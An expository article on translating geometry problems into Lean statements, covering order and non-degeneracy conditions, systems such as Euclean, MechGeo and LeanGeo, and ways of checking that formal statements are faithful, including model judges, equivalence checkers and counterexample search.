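None of these scores is backed by a proof kernel. A symbolic solver gives a correct answer if the description matches the problem, the stored theorems are true and the program applies them properly. If a programmer leaves out one of a theorem's conditions, the solver can derive false results, and no independent checker will catch them. In Lean, a user would have to prove the theorem first, which would expose the missing condition. *Euclean* (2026), a paper on a system that translates geometry text into Lean, points to documented flaws of this kind in the language of AlphaGeometry, Google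 DeepMind's olympiad geometry program. Li and colleagues say that their lemma suggestions do not replace formal proof certification. GeoReform offers even less assurance, because a language model writes the final solution and nothing verifies its steps.

Neither a solver nor a kernel can detect a misread figure. SD-GPS training may even reward a misreading, since a wrong description that happens to produce the right number receives the full reward.

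### Reading a proof from a picture

The systems described so far use the figure to find out what the problem is, but a figure can also contain the idea of the proof. A familiar example shows four copies of a right triangle arranged inside a square in two ways. Comparing the areas left over proves the Pythagorean theorem. *PWW-Bench* (2026) collects 403 such "proofs without words", one-page diagrams with little or no text. A model has to name the theorem, point out the parts of the figure that make the argument work and reconstruct the chain of reasoning. Another language model grades the answers against a list of criteria.

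In a pilot on part of the collection, all eight models failed badly at understanding the figures. Even when told the theorem, they did not reconstruct the correct proof. They answered in ordinary language, so unfamiliarity with Lean cannot explain the failures. A pilot with an AI grader is modest evidence, but it fits what He and colleagues found in MATP-BENCH, where models could add auxiliary lines to a figure but not use them well. Copying a right-angle mark into a hypothesis seems much easier for models than seeing why a figure proves something.

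### Does the diagram belong in the input?

Researchers disagree about whether a system for formal geometry should accept pictures. *Euclean* accepts only text and requires each problem to be fully stated in words, on the view that a problem that needs its picture is not yet rigorous enough to formalize. Its argument goes back to David Hilbert, who rebuilt geometry on explicit axioms so that no step would rest on what a figure seems to show. It also cites the IMO Grand Challenge, a contest to build an AI that wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The challenge's rules call for problems "fully specified in text".

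He and colleagues built MATP-BENCH on the opposite premise, that the picture and the words together make up the problem. The time they spent writing formal statements supports this. Each statement took about 25 minutes for a high-school problem, 30 for a university problem and only 15 for a competition problem, where less had to come from the figure. The Geometry3K counts also support the premise.

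*Euclean* is right about olympiad problems, and He and colleagues are right about school geometry. But Hilbert's demand applies to the finished theorem, and a Lean statement meets it wherever the hypotheses came from. The source therefore does not have to be in words, but someone has to put what the figure contributes into the hypotheses.

*Euclean* shows how hard the text-only rule is to enforce. About a quarter of its larger dataset of 177,597 problems comes from Chinese school exercises. The selection kept problems labeled as geometry if at least one formal statement compiled, but a statement can compile even when it omits a fact given only in the missing figure.

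Even when the text of a geometry problem looks complete, it may allow more than one arrangement. Shen and colleagues observe that people overlook the other arrangements because they read the problem with the intended figure in mind. For example, "D lies on BC" can mean anywhere on the line, on the segment including its ends, or strictly between B and C. A text-only system has no diagram to show which reading is intended, so *Euclean* has its model sketch a proof first and infer the arrangement from what the proof requires.

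## How does a geometry problem become a Lean statement?

In Lean, each of the three readings of "D lies on BC" produces a different theorem. Take a triangle ABC with D on BC, and the claim that AD is shorter than the longer of the sides AB and AC. Here is one way to state it:

```lean
theorem shorter_than_a_side
    (A B C D : EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin 2))
    (hABC : AffineIndependent ℝ ![A, B, C])
    (hD : Sbtw ℝ B D C) :
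    dist A D < max (dist A B) (dist A C) := by
  sorry
```

The hypothesis `hABC` means that the three corners do not lie on one line, and `hD` means that D lies strictly between B and C. The other readings change only `hD`.

| Reading of "D lies on BC" | Hypothesis in Lean | Is the theorem true? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D is anywhere on the line | `D ∈ line[ℝ, B, C]` | No |
| D is on the segment, ends included | `Wbtw ℝ B D C` | No |
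| D is strictly between B and C | `Sbtw ℝ B D C` | Yes |

Lean compiles all three versions, but only the third is true. With A = (0, 3), B = (−2, 0) and C = (2, 0), the sides AB and AC are both about 3.6 long. The first version is false because D = (10, 0) is on the line BC, but AD is about 10.4. The second fails only when D is at an end of the segment. According to Mathlib's *Betweenness in affine spaces*, `Wbtw` holds exactly when a point belongs to the closed segment, so D may equal B, and then AD equals AB. The third version is true because the distance from A to a point moving along a segment is always greatest at one of the ends.

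If the problem claimed only that AD is no longer than the longer side, the second version would also be true. It would be the better theorem, since it covers the endpoints and implies the strict version. The right hypothesis therefore depends on what the problem claims.

Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected problems for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), proposes rules for such choices in *IMO Lean formalization conventions*. He reads a stated "between" as strict, but he lets a point on a side or segment coincide with an endpoint unless that makes the problem false. *Euclean* instead translates "on segment" as strict betweenness. Myers's rule gives stronger theorems, but a translator who follows it has to notice when an endpoint makes the claim false, which takes some understanding of the proof.

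### Conditions that the words leave out

Strict betweenness is an order condition, a hypothesis that fixes relative position. Geometry statements also need non-degeneracy conditions, which exclude collapsed figures such as a triangle whose corners lie on one line. Problem setters rarely state either kind in full. Under Myers's rules, mentioning the angle XYZ implies that X and Z differ from Y, mentioning the line XY implies that X and Y are distinct, and a circle has a positive radius.

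Lean often accepts a statement without these conditions because its functions must return a value for every input of the right type. Where ordinary mathematics leaves an expression undefined, Lean's library assigns a conventional "junk" value, such as 0 for division by zero. According to Mathlib's *Angles between points*, the angle at a point is π/2, or 90°, when either of the other two points coincides with it. A statement that the angles of a triangle ABC add up to 180° would therefore compile without requiring the points to be different. It would be false, because if A, B and C are the same point, each angle is 90° and the sum is 270°.

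To refer to the incenter of a triangle or the foot of an altitude in Mathlib, the writer must first build a triangle object, which requires a proof that the triangle's corners do not lie on one line. Distances, angles, lines and collinearity need no such proof. *Euclean* describes such conditions as guards that Mathlib enforces at compilation, but this is true only when the statement uses a triangle object.

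Shen and colleagues found a flaw in their system's translation of Problem 2 of the 2007 IMO. The problem begins with a parallelogram ABCD and asks for a proof that a certain line bisects the angle DAB. The system translated "parallelogram" as two pairs of parallel sides, but if all four corners lie on one line, the sides are automatically parallel. With D = (0, 0), A = (1/5, 0) and B = C = (1, 0), every hypothesis holds for a suitable choice of the other points, although AB is 4/5 long and the opposite side DC is 1. The two angles that should be equal are 180° and 0°. Adding the hypothesis that A, B and D do not lie on one line repaired the translation.

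One problem in Lean-IMO-Bench, a test set of formal olympiad problems, lacked a condition on the order of points. In the problem, a circle is tangent to the sides AB and AC of a triangle at X and Y. The formal version required only that the circle be tangent to the lines AB and AC, so X and Y could lie beyond the corners, where the conclusion fails. Shen and colleagues say their repair requires X and Y to be in the interiors of the sides, but their Lean code uses `Wbtw`, which also allows the endpoints.

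Experienced people make the same mistakes in ordinary language. *A story with nondegeneracy conditions* (Myers, 2025) describes an example from the 2025 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad. The night before the first exam, a team leader noticed that Problem 3 was wrong if triangle ADE had a right angle at D or E, and the organizers had to add conditions to all 37 language versions.

### Three ways to represent the plane

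Researchers have built geometry in Lean on different foundations, which determine how a statement looks and what a reader has to trust.

In LeanEuclid, which Murphy and colleagues released in 2024, points, lines and circles are basic objects without coordinates. Their properties come from the axioms of System E, which philosophers devised to model how Euclid reasoned from diagrams. The user writes the steps that Euclid wrote, and LeanEuclid calls an SMT solver for the facts he took from the figure. An SMT solver is a program that checks whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true at once.

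In his first proposition, Euclid never proves that his two circles cross. LeanEuclid sends the solver the known facts, the axioms that introduce no new objects, and the assumption that the circles do not cross. If the solver finds a contradiction, the circles must cross and the proof continues. Murphy and colleagues formalized all 48 propositions of Euclid's first book this way, staying close to his text.

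The statements are long, however, because System E has to describe a triangle through its separate points and lines. Murphy and colleagues suspect this length is the main reason GPT-4 translated so few of their theorems correctly.

*LeanGeo* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends LeanEuclid to olympiad geometry. It adds 52 definitions, such as midpoint, circumcenter and radical axis, and a library of 260 proved theorems that later proofs can cite. To state that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, a user of LeanEuclid has to name three lines and say which points lie on them, while LeanGeo needs only one hypothesis, `IsoTriangle A B C`. LeanGeo can also use Mathlib's trigonometry, which Song and colleagues needed for an inequality from the 2001 IMO.

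Even convenient definitions can leave the order of points unspecified. LeanGeo's `Cyclic A B C D` means only that some circle passes through the four points, in any order. One of its theorems concerns two circles that meet at K and B, and a line through B that meets them again at A and C. People usually prove it for one figure, but the Lean proof must cover every arrangement the theorem allows. The English version printed beside it omits the condition that the line passes through B, which appears only in the picture and the Lean hypotheses.

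The third approach uses Mathlib alone and treats points as pairs of real numbers, as in the examples above. Facts that look obvious then need explicit proofs. To show that two circles meet, a prover has to establish that both radii are positive and that the distance between the centers is less than the sum of the radii and more than their difference. In Euclid's first proposition, the radii and the distance all equal AB, so these conditions are easy to prove if A and B are different, but the prover still has to write out the proof.

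| | LeanEuclid | LeanGeo | Mathlib only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic objects | Points, lines and circles governed by axioms | The same, with 52 added definitions | Pairs of real numbers |
| What is easy | Following Euclid's proofs | Short olympiad statements; citing standard theorems | Using the rest of Mathlib, and provers trained on it |
| What is hard | Writing statements briefly | Problems with many points, which slow the solver | Proving facts that look obvious |
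| What to trust besides Lean | The axioms and the solver | The axioms, nine more, and the solver | Nothing |

The last row matters because a false axiom or a bug in the solver could lead Lean to accept a false theorem. Murphy and colleagues note that Lean cannot fully certify the solver's results. Song and colleagues have the same problem. They ran into technical difficulties when they combined their way of storing axioms with a tool that turns the solver's answers into proofs the kernel can check. Their nine additional axioms, on topics such as similar triangles and areas, are familiar facts that System E could not derive.

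Mathlib's main weakness is missing definitions. Myers listed the 32 IMO geometry problems from 2006 to 2025 and noted which definitions Mathlib would need to state each one cleanly. Only 14 needed nothing new. The others needed notions such as the arc of a circle, an angle bisector or a convex quadrilateral, though Mathlib may have added some of them since. Writers can define such notions themselves, but they must get the definitions right. Shen and colleagues define a quadrilateral as convex if going around it means turning the same way at every corner. That rule would fail for polygons with more sides, since a five-pointed star also satisfies it. Their general definition therefore requires all other corners to be on the same side of each edge.

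Both of the leading translation systems of 2026, *Euclean* and MechGeo, use Mathlib as their target.

### Euclean's four stages

*Euclean* appeared in July 2026. One of its examples comes from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. HOW, BOW and DAH are equilateral triangles, WO = 7 and AH = 2. The points D, A and B lie on one line in that order, and the answer to prove is BA = 11. In condensed form, the Lean statement is:

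```lean
theorem three_equilateral
    (H O W B D A : EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin 2))
    (hHOW : dist H O = 7 ∧ dist O W = 7 ∧ dist W H = 7)
    (hBOW : dist B O = 7 ∧ dist W B = 7)
    (hDAH : dist D A = 2 ∧ dist A H = 2 ∧ dist H D = 2)
    (hDAB : Sbtw ℝ D A B) :
    dist B A = 11 := by
  sorry
```

The order condition `hDAB` is necessary because if the statement required only that the three points lie on one line, D could be between A and B, and BA would be 13.

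*Euclean* produces such statements in four stages, using a language model throughout. For its published datasets the model was DeepSeek-V3.

1. **Making constraints explicit.** The model turns what the text implies into hypotheses, such as the order of points on a line or the requirement that a triangle's corners are not in line.
2. **Anchoring the configuration.** Before writing any Lean, the model sketches an informal proof. Suppose the text says that P is on BC and the sketch adds the areas of ABP and ACP to get the area of ABC. That works only if P is between B and C, so the sketch reveals which reading the problem needs.
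3. **Mapping to Mathlib.** The system looks up how Mathlib expresses each notion, together with the conditions that go with it. A line through A and B comes with A ≠ B, and a circle with r > 0.
4. **Repair.** If Lean rejects the statement, the model receives the error messages and tries again.

The system can also add hypotheses that the problem does not need. The published version of the tournament problem has four, which state that D, A and B are collinear and that the corners of each triangle are not. They are harmless here because all four follow from the other hypotheses, since three points 7 apart from one another cannot lie on one line. Other additions narrow the theorem. When three points A, B and C are at distance r from O, the mapping adds an inequality that requires them to be in counterclockwise order, although it would be enough to require that they are not collinear. The formal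 theorem therefore excludes clockwise triangles, even though the result for them usually follows by reflection. *Euclean* acknowledges the risk of redundant or overly strong hypotheses.

### Why a proof sketch helps although fewer statements compile

The *Euclean* project measured what each component contributes by adding components one at a time. For each setting, it made 32 attempts at each of 30 competition problems, producing 960 candidate statements.

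| Setting (each adds to the one above) | Statements that compile | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic prompt | 125 | 13.0% |
| Look up Mathlib's version of each notion | 254 | 26.5% |
| Repair from error messages | 465 | 48.4% |
| Look up the conditions for each notion | 500 | 52.1% |
| Sketch a proof first | 480 | 50.0% |

Repair brought the largest gain, 211 statements, and the proof sketch reduced the count by 20. According to the paper, a model that has sketched a proof adds more hypotheses about the arrangement, such as strict betweenness or which side of a line a point is on. Each added hypothesis is more Lean that can contain an error, while a statement that leaves it out usually still compiles, so the compile rate favors incomplete statements.

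The last two settings were then compared on the same 30 problems, with three attempts each. The setting with the proof sketch produced a correct statement for 17 problems, and the setting without it did so for 13. Both settings succeeded on 10 problems and neither did on another 10. Of the remaining 10, 7 succeeded only with the sketch and 3 only without it.

This is the right kind of test, but a small one. If the two settings were equally good, chance would produce a split of 7 to 3 or wider, in either direction, about a third of the time. The better reason to sketch a proof is the mechanism, which fits the examples well. The order needed in "P on BC" does come from the proof. A bad sketch could mislead the model in the same way, by adding a condition needed only for that sketch's argument.

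### How often people accept the statements

In a larger check, graduate students with Lean experience judged the system's output for 180 competition problems rated at least 4 on a 10-point difficulty scale. They saw five statements for each problem, all of which compiled.

| Difficulty | Problems | First statement correct | At least one of five correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 to 5 | 53 | 50.94% | 77.36% |
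| 5 to 6 | 77 | 55.84% | 76.62% |
| 6 to 7 | 16 | 43.75% | 75.00% |
| 7 to 8 | 19 | 42.11% | 57.89% |
| 8 and above | 15 | 20.00% | 60.00% |
| All | 180 | 48.89% | 73.33% |

About half of the statements that passed Lean's checks were wrong. The last two rows by difficulty contain few problems, but accuracy still falls with difficulty when the groups are combined. The first statement was correct for 70 of the 130 problems rated below 6 (54%) and for 18 of the 50 harder ones (36%).

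In MATP-BENCH, by contrast, models wrote acceptable statements more often for the harder problems, probably because olympiad problems depend less on the figure for information than school exercises do. All of *Euclean*'s problems come from competitions and are given as text, so the harder ones mainly have more objects and conditions to formalize correctly.

The best-of-five figure, like pass@10, overstates what a user would get. The errors also cluster on particular problems. If every attempt at every problem had a 48.89% chance of being right, about 97% of problems would have at least one correct attempt in five. The actual figure was 73.33%, so the system got roughly a quarter of the problems wrong every time, and more attempts would probably not have helped much.

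### MechGeo's small language

MechGeo, which Shen and colleagues released in August 2026, addresses a different problem. A model that writes Lean directly has to know the exact names, types and notation of the current Mathlib as well as the geometry. MechGeo's statement generator, GeoFormalizer, lets the model write in GeoIR instead, a language with a limited set of notations for declaring objects, constructing new ones, and stating relations and values.

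A program then translates GeoIR into Lean without a language model. It parses the text and replaces each grammatical part with a fixed Lean expression from a table. If Mathlib changes a function's syntax, as it did with `inner`, the developers can update the table and translate the old GeoIR statements again.

The generator then checks and repairs each statement:

1. A program looks for errors in the GeoIR text, such as a point that was never declared or a relation with the wrong number of arguments. The model gets up to two rounds to fix errors of form.
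2. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, compares the Lean statement with the original problem and gives 1 for consistent, 0.5 for partly consistent and 0 for inconsistent.
3. A program calculates what fraction of the points declared in GeoIR also appear in the original text.
4. The total score is 0.7 times the judge's mark plus 0.3 times the fraction of points. The generator accepts a statement that scores at least 0.6. Otherwise the model gets up to two more rounds with feedback on the meaning.

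Under this formula, a statement that the judge rates consistent always passes, and one that it rates inconsistent always fails. A partly consistent statement starts with a score of 0.35 and passes if at least five sixths of its points appear in the problem. But counting points cannot detect a missing order or non-degeneracy condition, so a statement that lacks one can pass even when the judge rates it only partly consistent.

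Shen and colleagues tested the generator with the same seven models and 200 problems used for direct translation. The problems include 43 from the IMO and 58 from *Euclean*'s competition set. The table gives the percentage of statements that compile. It also shows results from a separate run in which the model wrote GeoIR once, without feedback.

| Model | Direct to Lean, one attempt | *Euclean* | GeoIR, no repair | MechGeo |
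| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.0 | 100 | 97.5 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.0 | 100 | 98.5 | 100 |
| GLM-5.2 | 51.5 | 67.5 | 97.5 | 100 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 71.5 | 70.0 | 64.5 | 93.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13.0 | 98.0 | 85.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.0 | 98.5 | 81.0 | 92.5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 8.5 | 45.5 | 57.5 | 94.5 |
| All seven | 36.6 | 82.8 | 83.1 | 96.7 |

With GeoIR, also in one attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded almost every time, compared with about half the time when they wrote Lean directly. Most of their errors in direct translation must therefore have been in the Lean rather than the geometry. DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 8% with direct Lean to 81% with GeoIR. Only Qwen3.7-Max, the best model at writing Lean directly, did slightly worse in the unfamiliar GeoIR language until it received feedback.

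MechGeo leads *Euclean* in the last row only because of its results with GLM-5.2, Qwen3.7-Max and MiniMax-M3. With the other four models, *Euclean* was slightly ahead, 99.1% to 97.4%. The conditions also differed. *Euclean* ran as an agent that could consult the compiler without limit for ten minutes per problem, and it averaged 14 to 116 model calls per solved problem, depending on the model. MechGeo makes at most five. MechGeo's clearest advantages are therefore lower cost and less dependence on the choice of model.

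Feedback about form alone raised the average compile rate from 83.1% to 96.9%, while feedback about meaning alone raised it to 88.7%. Using both gave 96.7%, no better than feedback about form alone. Feedback about meaning is intended to make more statements faithful, but Shen and colleagues do not compare the number of faithful statements across the settings.

MechGeo's translation of Problem 2 of the 2026 IMO is deliberately not literal. The problem places two points strictly inside certain triangles, but the Lean version requires only that they belong to the triangles, edges included. This weaker hypothesis makes the theorem stronger, so a proof of it also proves the original. Weakening a hypothesis is safe as long as the stronger theorem is true. If it drops a condition that the theorem needs, the statement becomes false, but Lean still compiles it. Lean compiled all 200 of the statements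 that MechGeo produced with Claude Opus 4.8, some of which later turned out to be false.

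## How do we know that a formal statement says what the problem says?

Compiling is both the easiest check to run on a formal statement and the weakest. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the compile rate overstates success on 227 statements from university textbooks. The translator was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search for library theorems and read Lean's error messages. Lean compiled 198 of its statements (87.2%), but only 131 (57.7%) also satisfied two AI judges. Three people then read the 67 statements that compiled but failed the judges, and found 54 of them wrong by majority vote.

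Most of the agent's gain in statements that compiled came from reading the error messages, but the judges rejected nearly half of those additional statements. A model that keeps editing until the errors stop can end up with valid Lean that makes a different claim. The other tests therefore compare the statement with the original problem, with a trusted formal version of it, or with the mathematical facts.

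### A language model as judge

A model judge reads the problem and the formal statement and decides whether they agree, as GPT-4o did for MATP-BENCH. Suppose such a judge wrongly accepts 5% of bad statements. If a model makes ten independent bad attempts at a problem, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and pass@10 then counts the problem as formalized. Extra attempts don't inflate proof scores in this way, because the kernel rejects every bad proof. Part of the 2025 gap between stating and proving may therefore come from the scoring.

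Measured error rates for judges are often higher than 5%. *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025) tested judges on slightly altered copies of correct statements. The altered copies still compiled and shared more than 95% of their characters with the originals. Two models with 32 billion parameters accepted about 9% of these wrong statements. At that rate, a judge would accept at least one of ten independent wrong statements 61% of the time. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026), a smaller workshop paper, found that a model judge caught only 63.3% of altered statements. The best judge in *ReForm* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the right verdict 85.8% of the time.

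None of these figures is for GPT-4o on the MATP-BENCH problems, but the benchmark's scores limit how often it could have accepted bad statements at random. After five attempts, about 58% of the problems still had no accepted statement. If GPT-4o had accepted 5% of bad statements at random, five more attempts would have passed 23% of those problems (1 − 0.95⁵) and raised the average score by about 13 points. The score rose by about 3 points. Even if all of those late successes were judging errors, GPT-4o's random error rate was only about 1% per attempt.

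A model often makes the same error in every attempt, and a judge that overlooks it once will probably overlook it again. Such errors inflate the score for one attempt as much as the score for ten, so comparing the two scores cannot reveal them. Judging may have made the 2025 gap look wider than it was, but repeated sampling probably contributed little.

Judges can also be too strict. Zhang and colleagues' test accepts a statement if it compiles and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro give it at least 9 points out of 10. They compared its verdicts with those of three human reviewers on 59 statements written by Aristotle, a Lean-based system from the company Harmonic. The human majority agreed with the test on 54 statements, confirming 44 of its 46 acceptances but only 10 of its 13 rejections. Across all systems, Gemini accepted 98.7% of the statements that GPT-5.2 accepted, so adding it as a second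 judge made little difference. Language models tend to make similar mistakes, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent readers.

As translators improve, the judge's mistakes make up a larger share of the measured errors. GPT-5.2, as judge, accepted 83% of the statements written by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but only 21% of its own one-shot translations. Zhang and colleagues had other models review the 54 rejected statements from the newer models, and the reviewers found only 4 real translation errors. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, which weakens the result somewhat, but the same review procedure had matched human reviewers well on 69 earlier rejections.

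### Human readers

Researchers usually measure a judge against human verdicts, but people also disagree with each other. In that study, each pair of the three reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of the cases. One dispute concerned a Lean statement that a certain map between groups is injective. The original also said that the map is a homomorphism, meaning that it respects multiplication. The Lean statement did not mention this property because the map's type already guaranteed it. Two reviewers rejected the statement and one accepted it. They understood the mathematics equally well but applied different standards.

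People also make plain mistakes, even in published test sets. ProofNet is a widely used collection of 371 undergraduate exercises with formal statements. In *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found formalization errors in 118 (31.8%) of its Lean 4 statements. *ReForm* reports semantic errors in 38.5% of the human-written statements in ProofNet and in 16.4% of those in miniF2F, a set of competition problems.

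### Equivalence with a trusted statement

If a correct formal version already exists, a program can try to prove that the new statement and this reference imply each other. The result is a proof that Lean can check, so no one has to trust a judge's opinion. But ordinary logical equivalence is far too generous, as this short Lean example shows:

```lean
example : Nat.Prime 5 ↔ Irrational (Real.sqrt 2) :=
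  ⟨fun _ => irrational_sqrt_two, fun _ => by norm_num⟩
```

It proves that 5 is prime if and only if the square root of 2 is irrational. The two parts in angle brackets prove the two directions. Each begins with `fun _`, which ignores the assumption, and then proves the conclusion without it. Any two theorems that the library can prove are equivalent in this sense. The isosceles triangle theorem is equivalent to the mistranslation that concludes only that M is equally far from B and C, because both are true. A stronger prover can pass more wrong translations in this way.

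In LeanEuclid, Murphy and colleagues had some protection against accepting unfaithful translations because their prover was weak. Their checker, E3, uses an SMT solver to try to derive the translation and the reference statement from each other, using the axioms of System E without most of those that create new objects. It also checks the translation for contradictions, since a contradictory statement implies everything. They checked 86 translations by hand. E3 had accepted 16, all of them correct, and had rejected 3 that were equivalent to the reference. In all their experiments, they found one accepted statement that happened to be equivalent to the reference but that a person would hardly call faithful.

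E3 can also show how a translation went wrong. In two rounds with GPT-4, it rejected 67 statements. It could derive 31 of them from the reference but not the reverse, which suggests that they were too weak. For 15 it could only derive the reference from the statement, and for 21 it could prove neither direction.

Comparing general mathematical statements in Lean requires a stronger prover, and therefore restrictions on what the prover may do. Poiroux and colleagues built a checker called BEq+, which assumes one statement and tries to prove the other using a fixed list of strategies, such as matching the two conclusions and then trying to show that the hypotheses carry over. On ProofNetVerif, a set of 3,752 human-labeled pairs of formal statements, 98.0% of the pairs that BEq+ accepted were correct (its precision), and it accepted 48.3% of the correct pairs (its recall).

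BEq+ misses half of the correct statements, but it is still useful for ranking systems. Across 65 combinations of models and methods, its scores correlated at 0.97 with accuracy as judged by people, while the share of statements that compile correlated at 0.66. Poiroux and colleagues conclude that the compile rate cannot replace human evaluation, though it may help compare runs of a single model.

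BEq+ still accepts some non-equivalent pairs despite its restrictions. For example, one reference in ProofNetVerif states that two disjoint closed sets in a metric space can be enclosed in disjoint open sets, while the candidate states only that two closed sets with an empty intersection are disjoint, which is true by definition. BEq+ accepted the pair because a library theorem proves the reference directly. The proof script contained the name of the assumed statement, but the proof that Lean built never used it.

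### Which steps may a proof of equivalence take?

*SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) first specifies which steps count as rephrasing. It counts two statements as equivalent if chains of these steps lead from each to the other.

| Step | What it allows | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logical rearrangement | Reordering or regrouping parts by pure logic | Swapping two hypotheses |
| Bridge rewriting | Replacing an expression by one that a library equation or "if and only if" theorem identifies with it | Replacing "A is equally far from B and C" by "A is on the perpendicular bisector of BC" |
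| Change of variables | Adding a variable, or filling one in with a specific object | Applying a claim about every triangle ABC to triangles with A at the origin |
| Structural weakening | Moving to a weaker statement by pure logic | Shortening "the medians meet at a point that divides each of them 2:1" to "the medians meet at a point" |

The last two steps can lose information, so the definition requires a chain in each direction. A translation that covers only a special case usually has a chain from the reference but not one back to it.

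The program that searches for these chains does not use a language model. It also audits the proof term, the complete record of inferences that Lean checks, to see whether the proof uses the assumed statement. One audit reruns the same steps without that statement, and if the proof still works, the program discards the proof.

The table compares SemantEq with BEq+ on the 1,303 ProofNetVerif test pairs that compile in the Lean version used for the experiment.

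| Labels | Checker | Correct pairs accepted | Correct pairs missed | Wrong pairs accepted | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published | SemantEq | 242 | 229 | 0 | 100.0 | 51.4 |
| Published | BEq+ | 230 | 241 | 8 | 96.6 | 48.8 |
| Revised | SemantEq | 242 | 127 | 0 | 100.0 | 65.6 |
| Revised | BEq+ | 228 | 141 | 10 | 95.8 | 61.8 |

Li and colleagues produced the revised labels by reviewing the pairs that people had marked as equivalent. They changed 102 of the 471 labels, all to "not equivalent", which is more evidence that human readers often miss errors. But they looked again at 88 of those pairs because their own tools had failed to certify them, so the change was likely to raise their method's recall. The published labels give a fairer estimate of recall, and on them SemantEq's advantage over BEq+ is small. Its gain in precision is clearer. On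 100 wrong pairs chosen to be difficult, BEq+ accepted 54 and SemantEq accepted none.

A language model can find more of the chains than the search program, but it also takes more shortcuts. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to prove both directions for 407 equivalent pairs and 104 non-equivalent ones. When the prompt set no rules beyond correctness, the model's proofs compiled in both directions for 45 of the 104 non-equivalent pairs. A version of the audit for proofs written by models rejected all 45. Under the best prompt, the audit accepted 330 of the 407 equivalent pairs, compared with 266 for the search program. With the audit checking its proofs, a stronger prover can find more good translations without letting more bad ones through.

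The bridge steps are the weak point of the definition, as the isosceles triangle shows. The two Mathlib theorems about perpendicular bisectors that proved the statement are both "if and only if" theorems, so they count as bridges. Once M is replaced by the midpoint of BC, they turn "if AB = AC, then AM is perpendicular to BC" into "if AB = AC, then AB = AC". Because these steps are reversible, the definition counts the theorem as equivalent to an empty statement. To catch such cases, the search program has an audit that rejects a pair if it can prove part of one statement without using the other. The paper acknowledges that not every Mathlib equivalence merely restates the same idea.

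SemantEq also needs a trusted reference, and it accepts a translation that copies a mistake in that reference. *ShadowBench* (2026) replaces the single reference with several auxiliary statements for each problem, which a model drafts and experts review. A correct translation must imply each of them and follow from all of them together. Two experts judged every statement that this test accepted to be correct, and the test did not accept only three of the statements that the experts accepted. But someone has to prepare the auxiliary statements for every new problem.

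### Searching for a counterexample

A false statement cannot be a faithful translation of a true theorem. A counterexample therefore exposes a bad translation without a judge or a reference. Che, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ProofPatch*, built a tool for human reviewers that runs three such probes on every Lean statement:

- It looks for a counterexample to the statement as written.
- It replaces the conclusion with `False`. If Lean can prove the result, the hypotheses contradict each other and the statement is true for an empty reason.
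- It drops each hypothesis in turn. If the statement is still provable, the hypothesis was unnecessary. If a counterexample appears, the hypothesis was needed.

One example states that n − m + m = n for natural numbers with m ≤ n. Without the condition, the left side is 1 when n = 0 and m = 1, because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at 0. In a set of 1,527 statements with known labels, 88% to 96% of those that this kind of evidence flagged as unfaithful were unfaithful.

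The tool finds many counterexamples by trying random values, which works well for whole numbers. Random points in the plane almost never satisfy a condition such as lying on one circle, so finding counterexamples in geometry requires a prover that can work out suitable coordinates. MechGeo's prover tries to prove or refute a statement. To refute one, it usually gives exact coordinates and proves in Lean that they satisfy the hypotheses but not the conclusion.

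Shen and colleagues compared this prover with human readers on the 200 statements that MechGeo had generated with Claude Opus 4.8. Three experts judged each statement by majority vote. The prover, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, then had two hours for each statement.

| Experts' verdict | Proved | Refuted | Neither | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faithful | 128 | 22 | 7 | 157 |
| Not faithful | 17 | 23 | 3 | 43 |
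| Total | 145 | 45 | 10 | 200 |

The experts accepted 157 of the 200 statements, but the prover disproved 22 of those, about one in seven. The experts had overlooked collapsed figures and unusual orders of points. So at most 135 statements were faithful, or 67.5% rather than the 78.5% the experts reported.

The prover also proved 17 of the statements that the experts had rejected. Some of these mismatches may be harmless, for example if the formal theorem is stronger than the problem, but a proof doesn't show whether the statement matches the problem. Counting every proved statement as a solved problem would have credited MechGeo with 145 problems, although the experts considered only 128 of those statements faithful. Each check found errors that the other missed, since a counterexample exposes a false statement and a reader can notice a true statement that doesn't match the problem.

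### A flat parallelogram

MechGeo's translation of Problem 2 of the 2007 International Mathematical Olympiad allows a parallelogram to collapse onto a line, and it shows why readers miss such errors. In the problem, ABCD is a parallelogram, and B, C, E and D lie on one circle. A line through A crosses the side DC at an interior point F and meets the line BC at G, and EF, EG and EC are equal. The task is to prove that the line through A bisects the angle DAB.

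In Lean, the two pairs of parallel sides became two pairs of linearly dependent vectors, A − B with C − D and A − D with C − B. Two vectors in the plane are dependent if they are parallel or if one of them is zero. The counterexample that the prover found for Shen and colleagues puts every point except E on the horizontal axis, with D at 0, A at 1/5, F and G at 1/2, and B and C at 1. E is at (3/4, 1).

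This figure satisfies every hypothesis in the Lean statement.

| Hypothesis | Check |
| --- | --- |
| A − B and C − D are dependent | (−4/5, 0) and (1, 0) are parallel |
| A − D and C − B are dependent | C − B is zero |
| B, C, E and D lie on one circle | B = C, which leaves three points that are not in line |
| F is strictly between D and C | 1/2 is between 0 and 1 |
| A, F and G are in line, and so are B, C and G | All of them are on the horizontal axis |
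| EF = EC and EG = EC | All three distances are √17/4 |
| D ≠ A and A ≠ B | 0, 1/5 and 1 are different |

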